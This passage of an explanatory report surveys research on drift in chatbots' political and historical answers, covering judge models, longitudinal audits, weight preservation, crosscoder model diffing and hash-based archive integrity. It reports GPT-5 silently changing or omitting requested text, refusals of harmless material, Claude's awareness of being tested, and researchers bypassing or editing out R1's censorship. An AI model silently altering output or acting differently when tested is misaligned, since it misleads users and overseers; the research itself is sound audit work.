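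An effect of this size is unlikely to explain why a chatbot names the governor one year and leaves him out the next. It could still produce apparent drift in a single account, because the chatbot may have much more information about its user in October than it had in March. Switching memory off does not remove all personalisation, since the model often still has access to the user's name and approximate location.

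A tester can reduce variation from personalisation and location by using new accounts in the same place both times. Repeating the questions with a group of real users would catch changes that new accounts miss. For example, if a company made personalisation stronger, the answers given to Democrats might move left and those given to Republicans right, while the average answer and the answers given to new accounts stayed the same.

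### Errors by the AI that sorts the replies

A change in the judge, the AI model that sorts or scores replies, can look exactly like drift. Suppose 90 of every 100 replies state that the governor gave the order, both in spring and in autumn. In spring the judge counts all 90. By autumn its developer has updated it, and it misses 15 of the 90, perhaps because those replies call him "the head of the provincial administration". The tester records a fall from 90 to 75, as in the worked example, although the chatbot has not changed.

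A newer judge is not always better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges of increasing size from one developer and successive releases from another. Only one upgrade, a step up in size, brought a reliable improvement. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tests judges of search results, found that a later version got some cases wrong that an earlier version had judged correctly.

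The best protection is to keep the full text of the old replies, not just their scores, so that one judge can sort both sets in the same session, in random order and without labels showing which is older. A judge that misses one in six statements of a fact will usually miss about the same share in both sets, unless the new version's style makes the fact harder to recognise. The check of the judge against human readers should therefore report errors separately for each version.

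The tester should also record the exact version of the judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the main runs requested the latest version of one judge but did not log which version answered, so those runs alone can't rule out a switch between versions. A smaller study on the same day did log the version and found only one throughout, so a switch is unlikely.

An unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 requests, then repeated the comparisons with the same settings. The overall score moved by only about one point, but the verdict changed on 21.2% of the requests. Checking whether a reply contains a particular fact is easier than choosing the better of two answers. But in a task closer to such checking, described in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*,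 one judge gave consistent verdicts on only 71 of 82 items. The proportions in a large sample are therefore much more reliable than the verdict on any single reply.

Random errors by the judge can also hide a real change. If the judge misclassifies 10% of replies of each kind, true rates of 90% and 75% will appear as 82% and 70%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 12, and under Bonferroni's correction the tester needs about 417 replies per version instead of 212.

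Yang and colleagues found that asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps little if the judge keeps making the same mistake. A second judge from another company may make different mistakes. The Princeton researchers used one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, but OpenAI also owns ChatGPT, the chatbot they were testing, so its judge might share some of ChatGPT's slant.

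If the original judge is no longer available, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing its replacement on a fixed set of old examples before using it on anything new. If the replacement is stricter or more lenient by a steady amount, the tester can adjust its scores. If it ranks the examples in a different order, the tester has to use it to rescore all the old replies. A replacement that cannot tell the examples apart should not be used.

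## What have repeated tests of AI systems found?

Several research teams have repeatedly asked AI systems the same questions, some for a month and some for most of a year. All the teams saw answers change. Most of the changes were small, and the researchers could seldom say why they happened.

### Daily questions during an election

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran an early large test from July to November 2024, described in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions, asked each in 22 ways, and sent most of them to 12 models nearly every day. This cost about $33,500, on top of free credits from OpenAI and Google. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the study is now mainly useful for its method.

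Eight of the models had no web access, so campaign news could not reach them. The researchers set these models' temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness. They also included questions whose answers should not have changed, such as how a candidate voted before 2024.

A program turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, the researchers averaged the lists over the whole period ($\bar{u}$) and measured how far each day's list ($u$) was from that average:

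$$1-\frac{u\cdot\bar{u}}{\|u\|\,\|\bar{u}\|}.$$

This is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The distances jumped on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and stayed at their new levels. Only the October jump has a known cause. OpenAI began serving a newer version of GPT-4o under the same name. The 3 September jump affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day. The researchers were also requesting a fixed, dated version of at least one affected model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so perhaps they also changed something in their own program that affected the other models.

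The change was trivial in any case. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical reply was that nobody could accurately predict the candidates' vote shares. Afterwards, the typical reply began with an apology but was otherwise much the same.

Some of the irregular day-to-day swings changed the content more. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances, one reply mentioned his poor polling and an investigation into his son. A later one listed classified documents, his age and the economy. The program cut every reply off after about 100 words, so the later one may have ended before it mentioned the son. A reader with only these two replies might conclude that someone had removed the mention of him.

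### Refusals on 3,121 Wikipedia pages

Refusals are easier to count than changes in meaning. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals over time. Every two weeks it sends models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages with the instruction "repeat after me". The pages cover 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. The researchers use the same version of each page every time, so edits to Wikipedia cannot affect the results.

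Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of all the pages, but about 31% of those on topics sensitive in China.

OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less often than earlier models. However, GPT-5 more often replaced or left out parts of the text without openly refusing, and AI Watchman does not count such replies. Some of the apparent fall in refusals may therefore have occurred because GPT-5 silently changed or omitted text instead of openly refusing.

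OpenAI did not announce two other changes. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. On 3 September, Texas legislators passed a bill letting private citizens sue distributors of abortion pills. Dai and colleagues say the bill and the abortion refusals may be connected, but that they can only speculate.

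Each topic has only about ten pages, so a few refusals can produce a large percentage. The 20% for abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-5's stated reason was that they contained medical instructions and dosages, which could reflect caution about medical advice as easily as politics. These stated reasons are not reliable, though. GPT-4.1's stated reason was length for about 70% of its refusals, including one of a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, but in more than 380 cases it repeated a longer page.

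AI Watchman sends each page only once per round, so Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time. It refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page.

The fourth page, "Anti-abortion movements", is the most informative. GPT-4.1 had not refused it in any earlier round, but now refused it 75 times out of 100. If the refusal rate had always been 75%, the chance of even three rounds in a row without a refusal would have been only 1.6% ($0.25^3$), so the rate probably rose. The size of the rise is unknown because nobody had sent the page 100 times in July.

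A model's refusal to repeat thousands of words is also weak evidence about how it answers ordinary questions. GPT-5, for example, refused to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against powerful men, but offered a neutral overview instead.

### A stable month with three interruptions

AI Watchman and the election study both used the access that companies sell to developers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested the chat apps that ordinary people use. Twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot setups to score, from −5 to +5, the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US administrations. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the other two were Google's Gemini and a chatbot from the French company Mistral.

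Vasilyev's study came closest of these to finding no drift. Two scores for the same action from the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Scores a day apart differed slightly more, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day. Over the next 24 days the gap grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. For most of the chatbots, waiting 25 days changed the scores less than switching to another chatbot.

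Stable scores can still be wrong. All five setups rated Obama's actions highest and those of Trump's second term lowest throughout the month, which could reflect a constant bias.

Even in this calm month, Vasilyev found three changes in the services behind the apps:

- On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its app. The main visible sign was a renamed menu option, but the scores became milder and the chatbot's stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. Both stayed that way.
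- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 said that its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were also about 16% longer, and it gave twice as many scores of zero. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the existing Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral. Scores of zero, normally at most 2.5% of the total, rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at another. The episode ended on the day of the release. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 shows no change in that period, and the cause is unknown.

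The Opus scores moved towards zero for all four administrations, so the change favoured neither party. But researchers testing monthly might have missed it, and a baseline collected on one of those five days would have made the model's normal behaviour look like drift.

### A shift to the right

Studies that compare successive versions of ChatGPT mostly agree on a direction. Several use the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It produces an economic score, where negative means left-wing, and a social score, where negative means libertarian.

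Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, gave each model the test 100 times. GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic scale and −6.07 on the social scale, while GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73. Differences this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, but the researchers call the reduction in bias negligible.

Some of the difference between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores may be a difference in style. GPT-3.5 chose one of the two "strongly" options 31% of the time, and GPT-4 only 3%. A model that agrees with the same statements less emphatically will score closer to the centre. Both versions also date from March 2023, so the study compares two products rather than one product over time.

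*“Turning right”?* also found a statistically significant move to the right in more than 3,000 tests, though newer versions of ChatGPT remained libertarian and left-wing. It did not link the move directly to changes in the training data. The study covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and used the same questionnaire, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*.

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with 4,000 answers in total. Newer models again appeared less left-leaning, although their answers to personality tests still resembled those of progressives. RC Trust, one of the institutions involved, summarized the results more cautiously in *Tracking AI Bias as Language Models Evolve* (2026), saying that only some newer versions had moved, and only somewhat.

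Questionnaires are a poor substitute for the questions people really ask. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same 200 questions, based on real changes in regulation, every week for 36 weeks. The answers were generally neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became less certain and more hedged.

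For a reference source, the hedging may matter more than the move to the right. In the dock strike example, the chatbot goes from naming the governor to saying that historians disagree. A left–right score might not detect that change, and would not show who benefited from it.

The statistician Markus Pauly co-authored three of these four studies, so they are less independent than they look. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) write in *Same Model, Different Politics?* that researchers studying political drift typically assume the language of the questions makes no difference. The gap between Chinese and English answers on Chinese politics suggests that this assumption is risky.

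OpenAI openly says that it tests its models for political bias so that it can fix it. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes the company's internal test, which has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It reports that OpenAI's models are nearly objective when the prompt is neutral and moderately biased when it is emotionally charged. Reducing bias in a model that starts on the left will move it to the right. Trying to please a conservative government would also move it to the right, so readers cannot tell from the scores which motive caused the change.

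### Grok's treatment of liberal and conservative users

A model's average position can stay the same while its answers to particular groups change. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) looked for such changes in 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies. A scripted user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, then asked about one of five topics and pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics included abortion, climate change and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. Two AI judges from different developers scored the answers, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding.

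On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adopted each user's position, and Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and rarely answered anyone else. All the systems agreed with users about pizza, so some systems' restraint on abortion was specific to politics.

Timoneda also compared two releases of Grok. Grok 3 moved towards the user's view on abortion whether the user was liberal or conservative. Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Grok's average position stayed flat, so a test that reported only the average would have missed the change.

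This is the clearest one-sided change in any of these studies, and it matches Elon Musk's publicly stated preferences. But it is a single comparison of two releases, and it does not show whether xAI intended the result. The change could be a side effect of training meant to stop Grok from agreeing with users, if that training worked better on one side than the other. A baseline should therefore record what the test user has revealed about their politics, and repeat the questions with users from both sides.

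### Softened history

Most of these tests measure political opinions. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) covers subject matter closer to an encyclopedia's. The researchers collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and wrote two short accounts of each, one following mainstream scholarship and the other a documented revisionist version. They then had a model turn each event into 11 kinds of request, such as a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label or a social media post.

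Five medium-sized models answered the resulting 5,500 requests. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account. In a second round, the requests explicitly asked for the revisionist version.

| Model | Not closer to the scholarly account, neutral request | Same, when asked for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
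| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

After neutral requests, only 0.8% to 4.2% of the answers that failed the first check endorsed the revisionist version outright. Sanitized answers, which might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict", were much more common. They made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failed answers, or roughly 6% of all its answers to neutral requests.

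Ortu and colleagues call sanitization the main failure in every model, but their figures show that Grok-3-mini was an exception. It treated the two versions as equally valid in 44.7% of its failed answers, while sanitization accounted for at most about 42%.

The kind of request made a large difference. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most failures, and fact checks and textbook passages were among those with the fewest. Some of these failures come from the format, because a post limited to 280 characters has to leave something out and a set of debate arguments is supposed to cover both sides.

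Others are plain errors. One request was for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, which it did not name. The event was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded, but the model invented a burst dam. The answer omits a Soviet nuclear accident, but it looks more like a wrong guess than a defence of the Soviet state.

The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. For GPT-4.1-mini, one judge put the failure rate on neutral requests at 8% and another at 28%. When the requests asked for the revisionist version, two judges rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the most resistant, and the third rated them the least resistant. A repeat of the test would therefore have to use the same three judges. The majority verdict matched human readers' verdicts 86% of the time, but that check covered only 30 answers. No professional historian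 helped choose the events or write the accounts.

Ortu and colleagues tested each model only once, so their results show how easily the models can produce softened history but not whether they have drifted. The results still provide a baseline because anyone can download the events and repeat the requests. They also make a single sanitized answer weaker evidence that an owner interfered. A person had to make each of Le Breton's deletions, but these models soften some events without anyone having edited that particular answer.

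A user who asks for a one-sided speech usually knows that it is one-sided, so the high rates in the second round are less alarming than they look. But an owner could put a similar request in a system prompt, where the user would not see it. Ortu and colleagues did not test that, though models that comply so readily with users would probably comply with their owner too.

### How often, in which direction, and why

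| Study | What was compared | Direction of change | Known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Near-daily answers over 16 weeks | None clear | One of three jumps, a new version |
| Dai and colleagues | Refusals over one summer | Fewer overall, more on Israel and abortion | The overall fall, which OpenAI had announced |
| Aksoy and colleagues | Four GPT versions | Right | None established |
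| *Changing Tunes* | Weekly answers over 36 weeks | Slightly right, more hedged | Often coincided with new versions |
| Timoneda | Two Grok releases | Less accommodating to liberals | None established |
| Vasilyev | Twice-daily scores over 30 days | Mostly stable, with milder episodes | One of three, a new version of the app |

The table probably makes change look more common than it is, because a team that asked the same questions for six months and saw no change would have little to publish. But the tests could also have missed changes on subjects their questions didn't cover, and only Ortu and colleagues concentrated on historical events.

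None of these studies could show intent. At most, they show that a change coincided with a political event, and it is easy to read too much into that. AI Watchman tracks 52 subject categories, and several of them are the subject of controversy in American news every week. A rise in refusals will eventually coincide with a relevant bill or a war, even if nobody at the company is following the news. The Grok prompts published in 2025 are much better evidence of what an owner wanted, because they contain the instructions themselves.

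### Retired models

When a test finds a suspicious change, researchers usually cannot go back and question the old version. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of a voter who asks ChatGPT whether they can vote in a primary election. Scholars who later want to know whether such answers affected turnout cannot find out what ChatGPT was telling people at the time. Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends asking AI systems a wide range of questions every day or week, before anyone knows which answers will matter.

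Aksoy and colleagues recommend requesting models by their dated version names, so that a company cannot substitute a newer one unnoticed. This helps only while the company still offers that version. Once xAI withdraws a release such as Grok 3, nobody outside the company can check whether it also treated liberals and conservatives alike on a sixth topic.

Cen and colleagues published all their data, so anyone can still read the 2024 models' answers about Kamala Harris's voting record. But the data covers little outside the election, and no one can collect more answers from a model once its owner has switched it off. Old versions of open-weight models, however, can remain available. In *The Moving Target*, Fan (2026) audited twelve successive versions of open-source chat models, but warns that closed services need separate evaluation.

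## What can be learned from a preserved copy of the model?

Researchers can ask a preserved model questions that nobody thought to ask while it was in use. Suppose a historian in 2031 finds a diary suggesting that the harbourmaster, not the governor, sent for the troops who fired on the dockworkers. The historian wants to know whether a chatbot of 2026 ever mentioned the harbourmaster, and whether its successor stopped doing so. An archive of saved answers will help only if someone in 2026 happened to ask a question that brought him up. Anyone with both models' weights can ask each a thousand times in an afternoon.

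The owner cannot prepare for tests of a preserved copy, because it fixed the weights before anyone chose the questions. When people run the copy on their own machines, the owner also cannot see what they ask, so it cannot recognise testers and send them better answers.

With the weights, a researcher can make some comparisons without collecting hundreds of replies. The researcher can give the old and new versions the words "The order to fire came from the" and compare the exact probability each assigns to "governor" as the next fragment. But this tests only that wording, and a reply that names the governor may go on to say that historians disagree, so studying full answers still requires repeated questioning.

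### What the weights leave out

The weights are only part of what produced the answers people saw. Naseh and colleagues ran a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 10,030 questions that DeepSeek's R1 had censored. The downloaded copy clearly refused only 13 of them. Alibaba's web chatbot, which used the same model, was much stricter. A historian who had only the weights would wrongly conclude that the chatbot's users could discuss these subjects freely.

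One model can also behave differently on two companies' machines. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to R1 and several other models, most of them Western. R1's answers differed significantly from the other models' answers, but those from a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither copy differed significantly from the other models. The result for Amazon's copy is puzzling because Naseh and colleagues found the censorship in the downloaded weights. The gap might come from the settings or from the text each host places around the user's question, but the 2026 study did not establish the cause.

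To reproduce an old answer, an archive would need to store:

- the weights, in the same numerical precision that the service used
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments, and the template that marks where the user's question starts and ends
- the serving software and its settings, such as temperature
- every system prompt, with the dates when it was in use
- the output filters, which may be models with weights of their own
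- the retrieval index, or at least the pages the system fetched

The retrieved pages are the hardest to preserve. If the chatbot searched the live web, reproducing its answer would require a copy of the web as it was that day.

Even a complete set may not produce the same wording twice, but it should give each answer about as often as the old service did. If the old service named the governor in 70% of replies, a faithful reconstruction should do so in about 70%.

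### Who holds the copies

Anyone may keep a copy of an open-weight model. The developer can take down the download page but cannot recall copies already downloaded, just as the publisher of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* could not retrieve the Beria pages. Storage is cheap, since a model with 671 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 1.3 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

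The law could still make these copies harder to use. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) refers to reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, opposes such a ban. A ban might force a company to stop running a copy it held, though it would not erase any copies.

Outsiders depend on the company to keep the weights of a closed model. In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses heavily internally from then on. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests.

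In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a commentary from that month, Zvi Mowshowitz said the commitment went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but that people still lacked a practical way to use the old models. The commitment also does not mention system prompts, filters or retrieval indexes, and it gives no plan for the weights if the company closes.

Storing a model's files costs little, but Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Its *Model deprecations* page says that requests to retired models fail. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of the Claude app. Developers can apply for access, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic intends to approve these requests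 liberally but does not promise the same for other models. Outsiders can therefore ask Opus 3 new questions about the past, but they can see only its replies, not its weights.

OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026, but left developers' access unchanged at the time. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel and abortion rose in the AI Watchman tests. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to publish a policy on what happens to retired models' weights, but did not ask for access to them. The user compared the loss of GPT-4o to deleting the source documents of a historical moment.

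### R1 1776

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, an altered copy of DeepSeek's R1. Anyone can download both models, so outsiders can question them side by side.

To remove the Chinese government's censorship from R1, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, built a program to recognise questions about them in several languages, and used it to collect 40,000 prompts from its users, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. Perplexity then post-trained R1 on these prompts with new answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where the new answers came from, so outsiders cannot tell whose account of Chinese history the model learned.

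eWeek gives the example of a question about how Taiwanese independence would affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia. The original R1 recited Beijing's position on Taiwan, while R1 1776 answered the question.

Perplexity tested its new model, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges checked how often it evaded a question or gave a sanitized answer. According to the model's download page, its scores in mathematics and reasoning matched the original model's.

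Outside tests gave more mixed results. Naseh and colleagues sent R1 1776 all 10,030 questions and got no refusals and none of R1's stock replies. For 600 of the questions, they then compared R1 1776's answers with those the original R1 gave after they bypassed its restriction. Two AI judges rated the original more accurate, one in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. With 600 questions, these results are unlikely to be due to chance, but both judges were from OpenAI and may have shared a preference for the original's style.

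Some of the errors were plain. R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. He was neither, though he signed the charter. Here the retrained model no longer avoided the subject, but its answer gave a critic of the government a more heroic past than he had.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a different problem in a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. They compared the normal model, which stores each weight in 16 bits, with a compressed one that uses 8 bits to save memory. The compressed model refused ten groups of topics that the normal one discussed. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, it left its reasoning blank and declined, just as the original R1 had. Perplexity's retraining had apparently suppressed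 the old behaviour without removing it, since rounding the weights brought it back.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service had been running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025, so Naseh and colleagues' clean result probably dates from after the fix. An archive that had kept only the uncompressed 16-bit weights would have misrepresented what some users had been reading.

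A model like this can also be altered without retraining. Lin describes projects that found the weights most closely associated with R1's censorship and edited or removed them, with little loss of general ability. Other companies also build on Chinese open-weight models. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) compares one such product with GLM-5.2, the model it is built on, and includes China-sensitive questions in five languages. Palmyra x6 gave substantive criticism of political leaders in English, but its behaviour varied by language.

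### Comparing two models from the inside

Questioning two models can reveal differences only on subjects that someone asks about. Researchers with the weights can also compare what happens inside the models as they process the same text. Every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each fragment of the text. The lists from two models can't be compared directly, because each model may represent the same idea with a different combination of numbers.

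A crosscoder is a smaller program that learns to translate between them. Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, both with about 8 billion weights:

1. They ran both models on the same web pages and chat conversations, and recorded 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers.
2. For each pair, the crosscoder describes both sets of activations with one shared list of 131,072 features. Only about 200 features may be active at a time, which encourages each to stand for something specific.
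3. It then tries to rebuild each model's activations from the active features. Every feature has one pattern of numbers for Llama, $d^A$, and another for Qwen, $d^B$.
4. Training adjusts the features and patterns to make the rebuilding more accurate.
5. The relative size of the two patterns shows which model uses a feature:

$$\frac{\|d^A\|}{\|d^A\|+\|d^B\|}.$$

A result near 1 means only Llama uses the feature, a result near 0 means only Qwen does, and a result near 0.5 means both do. But the training favours features that help rebuild both models, so an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss differences between them. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the list, 5% in their main runs, for features that only one model could use.

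An AI model then labelled the features from the texts that activated them most strongly. One of Qwen's reserved features concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and others covered narrower subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's status. One of Llama's concerned American exceptionalism.

A feature's label may be wrong, so the researchers tested whether changing the feature changed the model's answers. They added or subtracted the feature's pattern in the model's activations while it was writing. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when they turned the party feature up and gave a more truthful answer when they turned it down. Turning up Llama's feature changed a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but turning it down had no clear effect.

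Across 30 prompts for each feature, an AI judge found that answers shifted strongly in the model with the feature and hardly at all in the other. A second comparison found a similar party feature in a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further.

The method is more useful for finding possible changes than for confirming them. Most of the features it assigned to only one model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. The party feature appeared in all five of the researchers' runs, the American one in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in only two or three. The researchers also expected to find political features because of earlier work.

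Researchers unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A list of test questions about politics would not have revealed this feature.

A feature shows that a model has a tendency, but not who, if anyone, intended it. Llama's tendency to praise America more likely came from the American web text it learned from than from an order by Meta. Qwen's tendency could likewise come from Chinese web text, which contains a great deal of state media. The models' owners may also have trained in either tendency deliberately. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim to know where the features came from. For DeepSeek's small model, the source could be Alibaba's training, DeepSeek's or both.

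### Traces of narrow post-training

A researcher looking for drift would usually compare two versions of one model, not models from rival companies. Jiralerspong and Bricken found in early trials that their comparison method could work poorly on a model and its retrained version. A simpler comparison works well when the retraining was narrow.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had retrained for a single purpose. Twenty had learned invented facts, for example about baking cakes. The team ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens of each text. They then either translated this difference into words or amplified the difference and added it to the retrained model's activations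 as it wrote. When they added it to a model with false baking facts and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about cake.

An AI agent with this information identified the broad subject of the retraining for 91% of the models, using at most five prompts per pair. An agent that could only question the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did much worse at identifying specifics, with the first scoring high in 30% of cases and the second in 1%.

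The traces also appeared in a harder test, in which the team used a much earlier version of the model, from before it had learned to chat, instead of the version just before the retraining. A historian who lacks the exact predecessor of a suspicious model might therefore still learn something from an older copy.

The traces are also easy to weaken. They became much fainter when the team mixed ordinary text into the retraining data, even at a tenth of the amount of invented material. When the amounts were equal, the agents' average score never exceeded the score given for naming the broad subject. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, but this loss was fairly small for two of the three models tested. Broad post-training, the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. The method might therefore catch an owner who retrained a model only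 on a new account of the dock strike, but miss the same account in a large routine update.

Newer tools may reduce this gap. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the crosscoder for use on narrowly retrained models, found the relevant change in all ten of its test models, while older methods found it in four to six. These were also models that researchers had altered for the purpose, so the result is weak evidence about routine updates.

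Nearly all of this work used small models because large ones are expensive to run. Loading the full R1 1776 takes about 1.3 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 17 AI processors with 80 gigabytes each. Naseh and colleagues say retraining a model of that size is beyond academic budgets.

Outsiders cannot make these comparisons on a closed model, however much money they have, because they lack access to its weights. Anthropic has compared its own models in this way to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested developed during training. It could use the same tools to look for a political change between two versions of Claude, but outsiders would have to rely on what it chose to publish.

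## How can outsiders prove that a record or a model is genuine?

In early 2026, Wikipedia editors found that the operator of Archive.today, a website that saves copies of other web pages, had apparently altered some of those copies. Heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that the aim was to discredit Jani Patokallio, a blogger the operator was feuding with. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* adds that the altered copies were of a blog post that Patokallio had cited but not written. Wikipedia banned links to the archive, although its articles contained hundreds of thousands of them.

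When someone accuses a chatbot of revisionist drift, its owner could likewise suspect the accuser of forging the archived answer or swapping the stored model for another one. The accuser may also have tested a different model from the one the public uses. Cryptography can show whether a stored file, such as a saved answer or a set of weights, has changed since a certain date. It is much harder to find out which model a company is running on its own machines.

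### One code for four answers

A hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one. The most widely used kind, SHA-256, is 64 characters long. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

An archive with thousands of answers can combine their hashes into a single code, using a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose an archive saves four replies about the dock strike, with the hashes 41, 18, 73 and 56. Real hashes are far longer, and the real rule for combining them is far more complicated. In this example, the archive combines two codes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. It combines the four hashes in pairs, then combines the two resulting codes, and publishes the final code, 24.

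Later, someone at the archive replaces the second reply, which named the governor, with a vaguer one whose hash is 52.

| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 41 | 41 |
| Reply 2 | 18 | 52 |
| Reply 3 | 73 | 73 |
| Reply 4 | 56 | 56 |
| Replies 1 and 2 | 49 | 87 |
| Replies 3 and 4 | 11 | 11 |
| All four | 24 | 38 |

Anyone who recalculates the final code now gets 38 instead of 24. If they also kept the codes for the pairs, they can see that the change is in the first pair and trace it to the second reply.

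The archive can also prove that one reply is original without releasing the others. It gives a reader the second reply and the codes 41 and 11. The reader computes the reply's hash, 18, combines it with 41 to get 49, and combines that with 11 to get 24. The proof stays short for large collections, taking only 17 codes for 100,000 replies.

### Dating the code

If only the archive keeps the published code, it can replace both the code and the reply, so someone else needs to record the code and the date.

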